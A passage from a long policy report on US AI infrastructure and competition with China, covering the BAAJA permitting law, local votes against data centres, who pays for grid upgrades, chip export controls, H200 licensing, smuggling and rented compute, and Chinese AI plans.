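In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would have narrowed reviews under NEPA. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* reported that the bill was still waiting in the Senate the following spring. Two Republican and two Democratic senators then negotiated a much broader bill, BAAJA. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with most Democrats against.

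The law sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and a 150-day limit for filing many lawsuits against federal approvals, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). Congress had already set a two-year deadline for the longest reviews in 2023, so the limit on lawsuits is the bigger change. The general time limit for suing a federal agency is six years, and lenders dislike projects that opponents can still challenge in court after construction has begun.

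*Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) lists two other changes that matter to developers. The federal government gains authority over the route and approval of some interstate power lines, and agencies will find it harder to revoke permits they have issued. The second change, known as "project certainty", won over many renewable energy companies, whose wind projects the Trump administration had obstructed, but it also makes it equally hard for the next Democratic president to revoke permits for gas pipelines.

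Trump called the bill a "BIG WIN for U.S. ENERGY INDEPENDENCE and DOMINANCE" in a post quoted by KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Shelley Moore Capito, its main Republican sponsor, spoke of affordability and a problem that had "festered for at least a decade", according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic sponsor, promised lower bills, union jobs and large cuts in emissions. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) found that the big AI companies avoided public statements on the bill, although KIOS counts many large technology companies among its supporters. After the November elections, an endorsement from an AI company might have lost the bill votes.

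The race does appear in other legislation. A separate U.S. Senate bill on large electricity users, introduced in 2026, lists "the global technological leadership of the United States" in its findings as a reason to act, along with reliability and household rates. But the permitting law would probably have attracted much the same coalition without an AI race. Oil companies, wind developers and unions had wanted something like it for years, and rising demand from data centres made it more urgent.

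Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, told KIOS that the bill is "agnostic about what gets built". It could therefore speed up a pipeline to an export terminal as easily as a power line to a data centre.

### Loans, tax and shares

Federal money has mostly gone to power plants and chip factories. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the electricity, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the restart would help America "win the AI race". But Constellation had announced the restart more than a year before the loan, so the loan mainly made the project cheaper.

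The tax law of July 2025 raised the credit for building chip factories from 25% of the cost to 35%, for factories that start construction by the end of 2026. It also lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. They would otherwise have deducted the same amount over about six years, so with a 21% tax rate and a 6% discount rate, the change is worth about $2 for every $100 of servers. Extending the chip-factory credit to AI servers, as Lehane requested, would be worth $35 for every $100.

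In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, an American chipmaker, in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company. The stake gives Washington some influence over a company with chip factories in the US, but NVIDIA's and Google's best chips are still made in Taiwan.

### One site's approvals

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needed little from the federal government. Construction began on private land in June 2024, and the first building was running AI work in September 2025. The table shows who controls each step. Its times for the grid and the equipment are typical figures, not Abilene's.

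| Step | Who controls it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, building permits and local tax breaks | City and county | Complete enough to start building in June 2024 |
| Air permit for the gas turbines | The state, applying the federal Clean Air Act | Two weeks |
| Connection to the grid | The Texas grid operator and the local utility | Two to three years for a new power plant |
| Large gas turbines | Manufacturers | Two to three years or more |
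| Large transformers | Manufacturers | More than two years |

Even the grid connection is outside federal control. Most of the Texas network doesn't exchange power with neighbouring states, as Lawson and colleagues explain, so FERC has no authority over it and the commission's June orders don't apply. NEPA hardly matters either, since a private site with its own turbines may give federal agencies very little to approve.

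Federal reform can help much more with a site on federal land, a project that fills in protected wetlands, or a gas pipeline or power line that crosses several states. How much time it saves depends on what else the project is waiting for. If a site needs a 24-month federal review followed by 18 months of building, and transformers ordered at the start take 30 months to arrive, it opens after 42 months. Halving the review cuts that to 30, but abolishing it saves nothing more, because the transformers still take 30 months.

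A project can also fail without reaching a federal agency. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant that would sell power to a data centre next door, a scheme worth nearly $1 billion. In November 2026 nearly 77% of voters approved a ban on data centres within the city, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). BAAJA does not give Smartland a way around the ban.

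### Did voters approve 44 of 45 limits?

An Asia Times commentary, which ran in Arabic in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, says voters approved 44 of 45 local limits on data centres on 3 November, and contrasts this with the crews building a new AI complex in Ulanqab, in northern China. The claim about the votes is nearly right. Its numbers match an early count by the Ohio Capital Journal, reported by WOWO, which listed 47 measures, with 44 results against data centres, one in favour and two undecided.

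Other counts differ in the totals but agree on the pattern.

| Count | Measures decided | Results favouring limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Capital Journal, shortly after the vote | 45 | 44 |
| The National Law Review, after a full count | 41 | 40 |
| Ballotpedia, for all of 2026 up to 4 November | 47 | 46 |

The middle row comes from The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) and the last from Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*. The totals differ partly because the sources count measures differently. Wilmington, Ohio, asked its voters four separate questions, so Ohio's 18 communities have 21 measures if each question counts as one. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 21 as the state total.

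"Limits" is also not quite the right word for Wilmington's questions, which would have allowed data centres on particular plots. About 80% of voters said no. The one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, was hardly an endorsement of data centres, since voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

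The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six outright bans. Many of the other measures cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or stop approvals for a limited time, such as 180 days, so headlines saying that every place had voted for a ban went too far. A 25-megawatt site could hold about 6,300 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, which is plenty for serving customers in a region but far too few to train a frontier model. Anthropic wanted a site 200 times as large for 2028.

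The towns that voted aren't a fair sample of the country, since citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot. But national polls have found similar views. Six in ten adults told the Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area.

### What has the opposition stopped so far?

More than 300 local bans have delayed only three data center projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. State laws often protect projects already approved, and many of the bans are in places where nobody had announced a large site. The count of delayed projects excludes those that developers quietly moved elsewhere, so the real effect is probably larger than 2.3 gigawatts and will take a few years to appear.

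The limits may even help companies that already have permission. The National Law Review reports early signs that approved sites with power are rising in value, because their owners will face less new competition.

Texas matters more than all the towns combined because projects there connect to the grid quickly. In November Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, defeated Governor Greg Abbott. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) describes her victory as a new uncertainty for projects that grid connections and environmental reviews had already delayed.

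Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, so as of December 2026 her election had not changed any rule. A lasting statewide moratorium would probably need the legislature's agreement. Claims that Texas had already stopped data centres with a pause in August 2026 deserve caution, because she would have had no reason to call for a general halt if one had been in force at the time of the election.

### Why people object

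Electricity bills are the most common complaint about data centres. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, says people raise utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocks on a door (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). In Memphis, the main complaint is air pollution, and local groups have fought the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site. Campaigners there and elsewhere argue that companies choose Black neighbourhoods for these sites. People in small towns object to noise and the loss of farmland. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

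Some of the anger is about how officials made the decisions. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre. Angela Huffman, president of the campaign group Farm Action, told WOWO that she objects to tax breaks for developers and to how little say residents get, but does not oppose AI.

The industry's replies address some of these complaints better than others. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, points to jobs, investment and local tax revenue. Infrastructure for America, another industry group, responded to the election results with a voluntary pledge to be open and to avoid straining local power and water supplies. BAAJA requires data centres to pay for grid upgrades but does nothing about their air pollution or water use, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects*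 (2026). The law may make things worse for people who live next to gas turbines, because it also makes federal approvals harder to challenge.

### Who pays for the grid?

A household's electricity bill covers the cost of power generation, long-distance lines, local lines and whatever else the state regulator allows. A data centre can raise the first three, and each increase needs a different remedy.

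In the simplest case, a utility builds a new line or substation for one data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers, so households pay for something they don't use. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group that opposed BAAJA, calculated that utilities in seven PJM states passed on more than $4 billion of such connection costs in 2024.

The price of generation is harder to deal with, because in much of the country auctions among power companies set it and every customer pays the result. Suppose a region's customers buy 100 gigawatts of capacity at $100 per kilowatt a year, or $10 billion in total. A new data centre pays the full cost of its own power line, but its demand raises the auction price by 5%, so the other customers pay $500 million more. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9 billion of the cost of one recent auction to existing and expected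 data centres.

More demand can also lower bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand was growing, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. The findings are consistent if serving new demand costs little where the grid has spare capacity and much more where it doesn't. PJM is short of capacity, so its customers have more reason to complain than the national record suggests.

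BAAJA requires data centres to pay, but accounts differ on which ones must pay and for what. Head Topics' *Senate passes sweeping bill simplifying permitting rules to build in America* quotes a summary under which "new data centers of 20 megawatts or more" pay the full extra cost of the infrastructure built for them. In WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, Whitehouse says the law covers "current and future data centers", and Wright says developers must also supply their own power. The difference matters greatly to households near existing data centres.

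The answer will depend partly on FERC, which the law directs to revise its rules on transmission prices. But its chairman, Laura Swett, said in June that it was up to state legislators to make sure costs are shared fairly. A rule about infrastructure costs won't change the auction price unless data centres bring enough new power plants to match their demand.

A utility may also build for a data centre that closes early or never opens, leaving households to cover the remaining cost. The Asia Times commentary suggests that governments should require financial guarantees from developers to cover this risk. Such guarantees would also discourage companies from requesting power they don't intend to use.

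Seven technology companies had signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge by spring 2026. Their promise to cover their own costs is useful, but it doesn't specify how regulators should divide the cost of a power line that serves both a data centre and a town.

### Are companies building faster?

American companies have built very quickly since the orders, but the orders probably aren't the reason. Abilene and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, two of the largest sites now running, were under construction before Trump returned to office. Companies had also begun spending far more on data centres before July 2025, which would have increased construction even with no change in the rules.

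The newer measures are too recent to judge. BAAJA became law in December 2026, and agencies and courts still have to apply it. FERC was still rejecting and revising operators' plans in the autumn. Lawson and colleagues cite a Cleanview analysis that found only 2 gigawatts of on-site power operating in mid-2026, about 2% of what developers had announced.

Wright said that more than a trillion dollars of projects "are just sitting there because permitting is holding them up", according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. A White House colleague put the total at $1.5 trillion. The administration's figures are of limited use here because they cover energy projects of every kind, and neither official said how many were for data centres or what else the projects were waiting for.

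A fair test would compare how long similar projects took, from first application to first power, before and after each measure. The effect should appear first in projects that depend heavily on federal agencies, such as long power lines, but these also take the longest to finish. The Midwest line that Lehane cites took 13 years. Even if the new law had cut that by five years, a developer who applied in 2027 would not get power until 2035.

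## Do chip export controls protect the American lead?

Export controls probably lengthen the American lead by a few months. They have clearly left Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips than they wanted to buy, but those companies made up much of the shortfall by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The US government set firm limits on renting in November 2026, too recently to have affected Chinese models. Licensed sales of NVIDIA's H200 chip, which caused much of the political argument, have so far added little to China's computing power.

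### What needs a licence?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants the licences. BIS says the 2022 and 2023 controls restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. They therefore cover tools and parts as well as finished chips.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. That catches small, efficient chips that individually fall below 4,800 but would be powerful if a buyer connected many of them.

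The controls also cover chipmaking equipment. The 2023 rules added machines for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Japanese and Dutch companies make some of the best equipment, so an American ban alone would have achieved much less. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which is now the tightest limit on Huawei's output. The same round added 140 organisations to the Entity List, as *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports. Sellers need a licence to supply listed organisations, even with goods that other foreign buyers can get without one.

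NVIDIA's best chips come from a factory in Taiwan. BIS can still control them through the foreign direct product rule, under which a product made abroad needs an American licence if its makers used certain American technology or equipment.

The controls depend on the buyer as well as the product. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, so a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended that change in November for a year, and Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the date it returns.

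The effect of the controls also depends heavily on how BIS reviews license applications. It can presume denial, presume approval, or judge each case separately. Changing that policy can open a market without changing any threshold, as happened with the H200.

### From the H800 to the H200

The October 2022 rules restricted chips based on how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. NVIDIA slowed the links between chips and sold the result in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. A year later BIS replaced link speed with performance density, which ended sales of the H800. It also extended licensing to 43 countries, because buyers were routing chips through third countries. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which does only about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but has faster memory.

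In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, put 18 countries in a favoured tier and limited how many chips many others could receive, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies never had to comply, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

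The Trump administration stopped sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China in April 2025, which led the company to write off $4.5 billion, and allowed them again in July after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump. Sims's *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* reports that officials hoped to keep China reliant on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason, quoted in Greenbot's *U.S. clears Nvidia to resume AI chip shipments to China*: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." China had agreed to ship more rare earths, which are used to make magnets that American industry needs. The trade may therefore have been sensible, but it had little to do with who leads in AI.

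In December 2025 Trump said that NVIDIA could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that this could slow China's push for its own chips while the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations stayed out of reach. A BIS rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers or reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers. A third party must test the chips in the United States, where the government also collects a 25% tariff. Buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening.

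### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 chip could rent one in Malaysia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to the October 2023 rule, which barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but left unclear whether renting out the chips counted. BIS now maintains that renting always counted. That will surprise many data-centre operators, because in May 2025 BIS described training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use, not as a violation in itself.

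The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or another restricted country, such as Russia or Iran, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule applies beyond the direct customer, so it also covers a foreign company that trains a model for a Chinese one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if their owner starts serving Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask the data centre who its customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a red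 flag. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless they are for a company based in the US that reports monthly.

A threshold of 750 chips still allows some serious work. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, which 750 similar chips could supply in about 155 days. But V3 dates from 2024, and frontier training now needs far more. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a developer can't split one large training run between two sites to stay under the limit. A company might still be able to answer users' questions with 700 chips rented in each of several unrelated data centres, because that work doesn't require linked sites. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. BIS may find it hard to tell from outside whether an exempt cluster is recommending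 videos or training a language model.

| What a Chinese company might want | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell or Rubin chips | Banned |
| H200s | A licence is possible, but NVIDIA has stopped shipping them |
| More than 12 million TPP of rented computing abroad | The provider needs a licence; some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines | The seller needs a licence |

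BIS will review the rental applications case by case, so the rule could turn out strict or fairly lenient. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add export controls.

### Two plans for winning the same race

Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, said as he opened a hearing on chip exports on 3 December that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence," according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott wanted to block chip exports to China permanently. Huang, the witness, also said in his written statement that America must win the global AI competition, but he wants to do so partly by selling chips to China.

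The case for controls is that China has plenty of electricity and good engineers but can't make enough advanced chips, so each chip it buys relieves its worst shortage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

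Some arguments for export controls exaggerate. In 2025 Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told reporters that a million H20s could significantly narrow, "if not overtake", the American lead. A million H20s do about as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s, which was less than 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. They couldn't have put China ahead, though their fast memory would have made them valuable for serving customers.

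Huang replies that restrictions give Huawei "a protected home market" (quoted in Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*). Huawei can use that market to grow, develop its own standards and then sell abroad, as he thinks China did with 5G mobile networks. If the world's AI runs on American technology instead, he argues, Washington has more say over who gets it. But Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, also told the senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. The disagreement is therefore over how advanced a chip China should be able to buy.

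The claim about Huawei is weak in the short run and stronger later. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply and is short of memory, so another customer who can't buy from NVIDIA doesn't help it make more chips in 2026. Over several years, though, guaranteed demand makes it safer for Huawei's suppliers to invest, and each developer that switches helps improve Huawei's software. DeepSeek is already moving its code from NVIDIA's CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware. Because a ban's benefit comes early and much of its harm comes later, the case for one is stronger for someone who expects the race to be decided by 2028 than for someone who expects decades of competition.

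Making China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing to accept them, and it mostly didn't. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET as saying that China had largely refused deliveries of H200s even before NVIDIA stopped shipping them. Chinese companies did come to rely on American chips in foreign data centres, and the November rule shows how much power that gave Washington. But cutting them off also gives every Chinese developer a reason to avoid American chips in future, which makes the leverage that Huang describes hard to use more than once.

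Supporters of chip sales to China also argue that the revenue pays for American research. China once provided 13% of NVIDIA's sales, and Huang has estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion a year. But Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said in November that the new rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for chips such as Vera Rubin. If NVIDIA can sell all its chips elsewhere, sales to China add little income for research and leave fewer chips for other customers. The investment bank Jefferies, by contrast, forecast that the rule could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year.

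Retaliation is a more serious problem for the infrastructure argument. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures against the November rule. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* reports that officials have also worried that tougher controls could lead Beijing to extend its ban on exporting rare earths used in electronics and AI hardware. An extended ban would quickly hurt a country trying to build data centres as fast as possible.

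### How much would the H200s add?

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but NVIDIA hadn't delivered any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 chips each, and in the three months to 25 October NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. On 17 November Kress announced, without giving a reason, that shipments had stopped.

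Assuming an H200 costs $30,000, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 of them. About 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter mainland China. Those would cost $18 billion at the same price, far more than NVIDIA reported selling. Either NVIDIA hadn't yet counted most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic as fast as an H100, but its better memory makes it more useful than an H100 for running models that answer questions. How much a batch of H200s would raise China's yearly AI chip supply depends on what else is counted in that supply.

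- Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s. This leaves out other Chinese chipmakers.
- The Institute for Progress expected the compute available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, or by 4.2 million. This includes smuggled and rented chips, and the estimate predates the November rule.

The chips in Hong Kong represent an increase of 68% (600,000 ÷ 880,000) under the narrow definition and 14% (600,000 ÷ 4,200,000) under the broad one.

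| H200s | Increase over Huawei's output | Increase over all new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (roughly what $2.4 billion buys) | 9% | 2% |
| 600,000 (reportedly held in Hong Kong) | 68% | 14% |
| 750,000 (ten buyers with 75,000 each) | 85% | 18% |

The licences would nearly double Huawei's contribution, but the same chips amount to less than a fifth of what China was going to get anyway. Opponents of the H200 sales can cite the first figure and supporters the second. If the November rule works, the opponents' figure will become the more relevant one, because there will be much less rented compute to compare the H200s with.

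Adding 600,000 H200s to China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would increase its compute by 13%. At the rates of progress used earlier to convert compute into months, that would shorten the capability lag by only two to four weeks. But a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents that bought its full 75,000 H200s and used them all for training would gain two and a half to four months.

### Smuggled and rented chips

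Smuggling has supplied far more chips than the H200 licences. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, about eight times the 80,000 H200s that $2.4 billion might have bought. In December, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. In November 2025 he had said that NVIDIA had found no diversion to China.

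NVIDIA sells to server makers, which sell to cloud companies and data centres, so it often doesn't know who the final user is. It has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips, but Huang told the senators that no company can stop smuggling alone.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA's general counsel put it on a no-sale list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang testified that this followed blocked attempts to inspect some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said NVIDIA has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is investigating. Huang hadn't told NVIDIA's board about his relationship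 with a former Megaspeed executive, and he denies giving her confidential information.

Smuggling by Megaspeed is therefore unproven, and the case adds nothing yet to estimates of how many chips reached China. It is relevant to enforcement, though, because the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 30 November 2026, 17 months after NVIDIA had decided to stop selling to it. In that time, another American supplier could have sold it chips without the warning that a listing gives.

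Renting was probably at least as important as smuggling. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, which includes rented chips, is 0.7 to 1 million H100-equivalents higher than Epoch AI's figure for legal and smuggled chips. The Jefferies forecast of $44 billion in NVIDIA revenue also suggests a large rental trade. That would buy 1.1 million B300s at $40,000 each, although the revenue includes other equipment and not all of those chips would have served Chinese customers.

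The November rule seems to have affected this trade immediately. NVIDIA reportedly told partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reports by the Financial Times and others. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can rent out. These second-hand accounts all describe Chinese companies losing access to chips. American companies may take over some of that capacity, as HeadTopics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO* predicts. If they do, the rule would increase American compute as well as reduce China's, and the added chips would already have electricity.

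### Are Chinese models late because of the controls?

The most direct evidence of a shortage is that DeepSeek and Moonshot had to limit access to their new models in 2026, but the models were still strong.

Evidence about capability is more recent and less certain. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which cites people familiar with the matter. One of them said the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

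The rule can't explain much of the delay up to then, because it took effect on 19 November, when the model was almost due. The same person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and claims that a new design lets its 750 billion parameters match models three or four times as large. Nobody independent seems to have confirmed that, but Z.ai was still making progress.

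Moonshot is more exposed, since it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. According to an anonymous source, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more in the worst case, if it loses all access to foreign computing power. That would move Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027. But BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Another Chinese company could also release a better model while Moonshot waits, and China's lag depends on its best model, whoever makes it.

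Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defences against distillation and limits on rented compute to slow Chinese models at different times, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Defences against distillation affect the later stages of training, so they slow updates to existing models first. Limits on rented compute affect pretraining, so their effects should appear later, in the next flagship models. If Chan is right, the lag measured in late 2026 provides very little evidence about the effect of the November rule.

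Huawei's chips could replace some of the lost compute, but the record so far is mixed. After officials encouraged DeepSeek to use them, it tried and failed to train on the chips, which delayed a model in 2025, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek and Z.ai have both continued to work with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign controls afterwards.

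### What would have happened without controls?

Chinese models have mostly stayed four to eight months behind American ones through two years of changing rules. We don't know what the lag would have been if NVIDIA had been free to sell to China, so the steady lag fits both a critic's claim that the controls made no difference and a supporter's claim that they stopped China from catching up.

Suppose that, without export controls, Chinese companies had bought 13% of the computing power that NVIDIA makes in 2026, the same as China's old share of NVIDIA's revenue. That would be about 3 million of the 23 million H100-equivalents. Adding them to the 4.6 million that China can already use would raise its compute by 65%, which would shorten its lag behind the US by two to four months.

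The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Chinese companies would have smuggled and rented fewer chips if they could have bought them openly, so the net increase would be smaller than 3 million. But the calculation covers only one year of sales and leaves out what they would have bought between 2022 and 2025. The 13% also comes from a period when controls already limited what NVIDIA could sell. And because NVIDIA can't make enough chips for everyone, selling more to China would have left American companies with fewer, which would also have shortened the lead.

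The comparison should also account for how Huawei would have fared if it still had to compete with NVIDIA in China. It would probably have sold fewer chips and had less help from developers with its software. Chinese researchers might also have worked less on saving compute, since that research grew after the 2022 controls. Leaving out these reactions makes the controls look more effective than they are, and the overestimate grows over time.

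The February 2027 deadline for existing rental providers may allow a better test, because Chinese developers don't all depend on the same chips. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on NVIDIA chips in foreign data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have done more work with Huawei. If access to chips matters most, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two during 2027. If the defences against distillation matter more, Z.ai should slow down as well, despite its work with Huawei. With only four companies and a few major releases a year, one unexpectedly good model could hide the pattern.

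## Is China running the same race?

China's government mostly isn't running the same race, judging by its published plans and its attitude to foreign chips, but several Chinese AI companies are. The government wants AI used throughout the economy and wants Chinese firms to make the technology themselves. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) much as American founders do. The distinction between the government and the companies became less clear in 2026, when the state became a part-owner of DeepSeek.

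### What the plans ask for

The 2030 date that OpenAI cites comes from the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in 2017. The plan called for China to keep level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. So OpenAI is right that Beijing wants to lead by then. But the plan came out five years before ChatGPT, and officials then cared most about facial recognition, surveillance and industrial automation, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. Their AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", when Beijing combined heavy investment with very little regulation.

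The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Phone makers could deliver much of that by adding an AI feature to every new handset, so meeting the target wouldn't prove that firms had changed how they work. The Chinese AI policy scholar Gong Ke told an audience at Davos that the document does not mention AGI or chips. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, he adds that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on adoption.

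China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is cautious wording for a national priority. The Chinese term is ambiguous, since it can mean either AGI or AI that does many kinds of task. Soon after the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the term in 2023, an article in the party newspaper explained that it meant systems able to do several jobs, and that these were at an early stage.

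### Ulanqab and the western data centres

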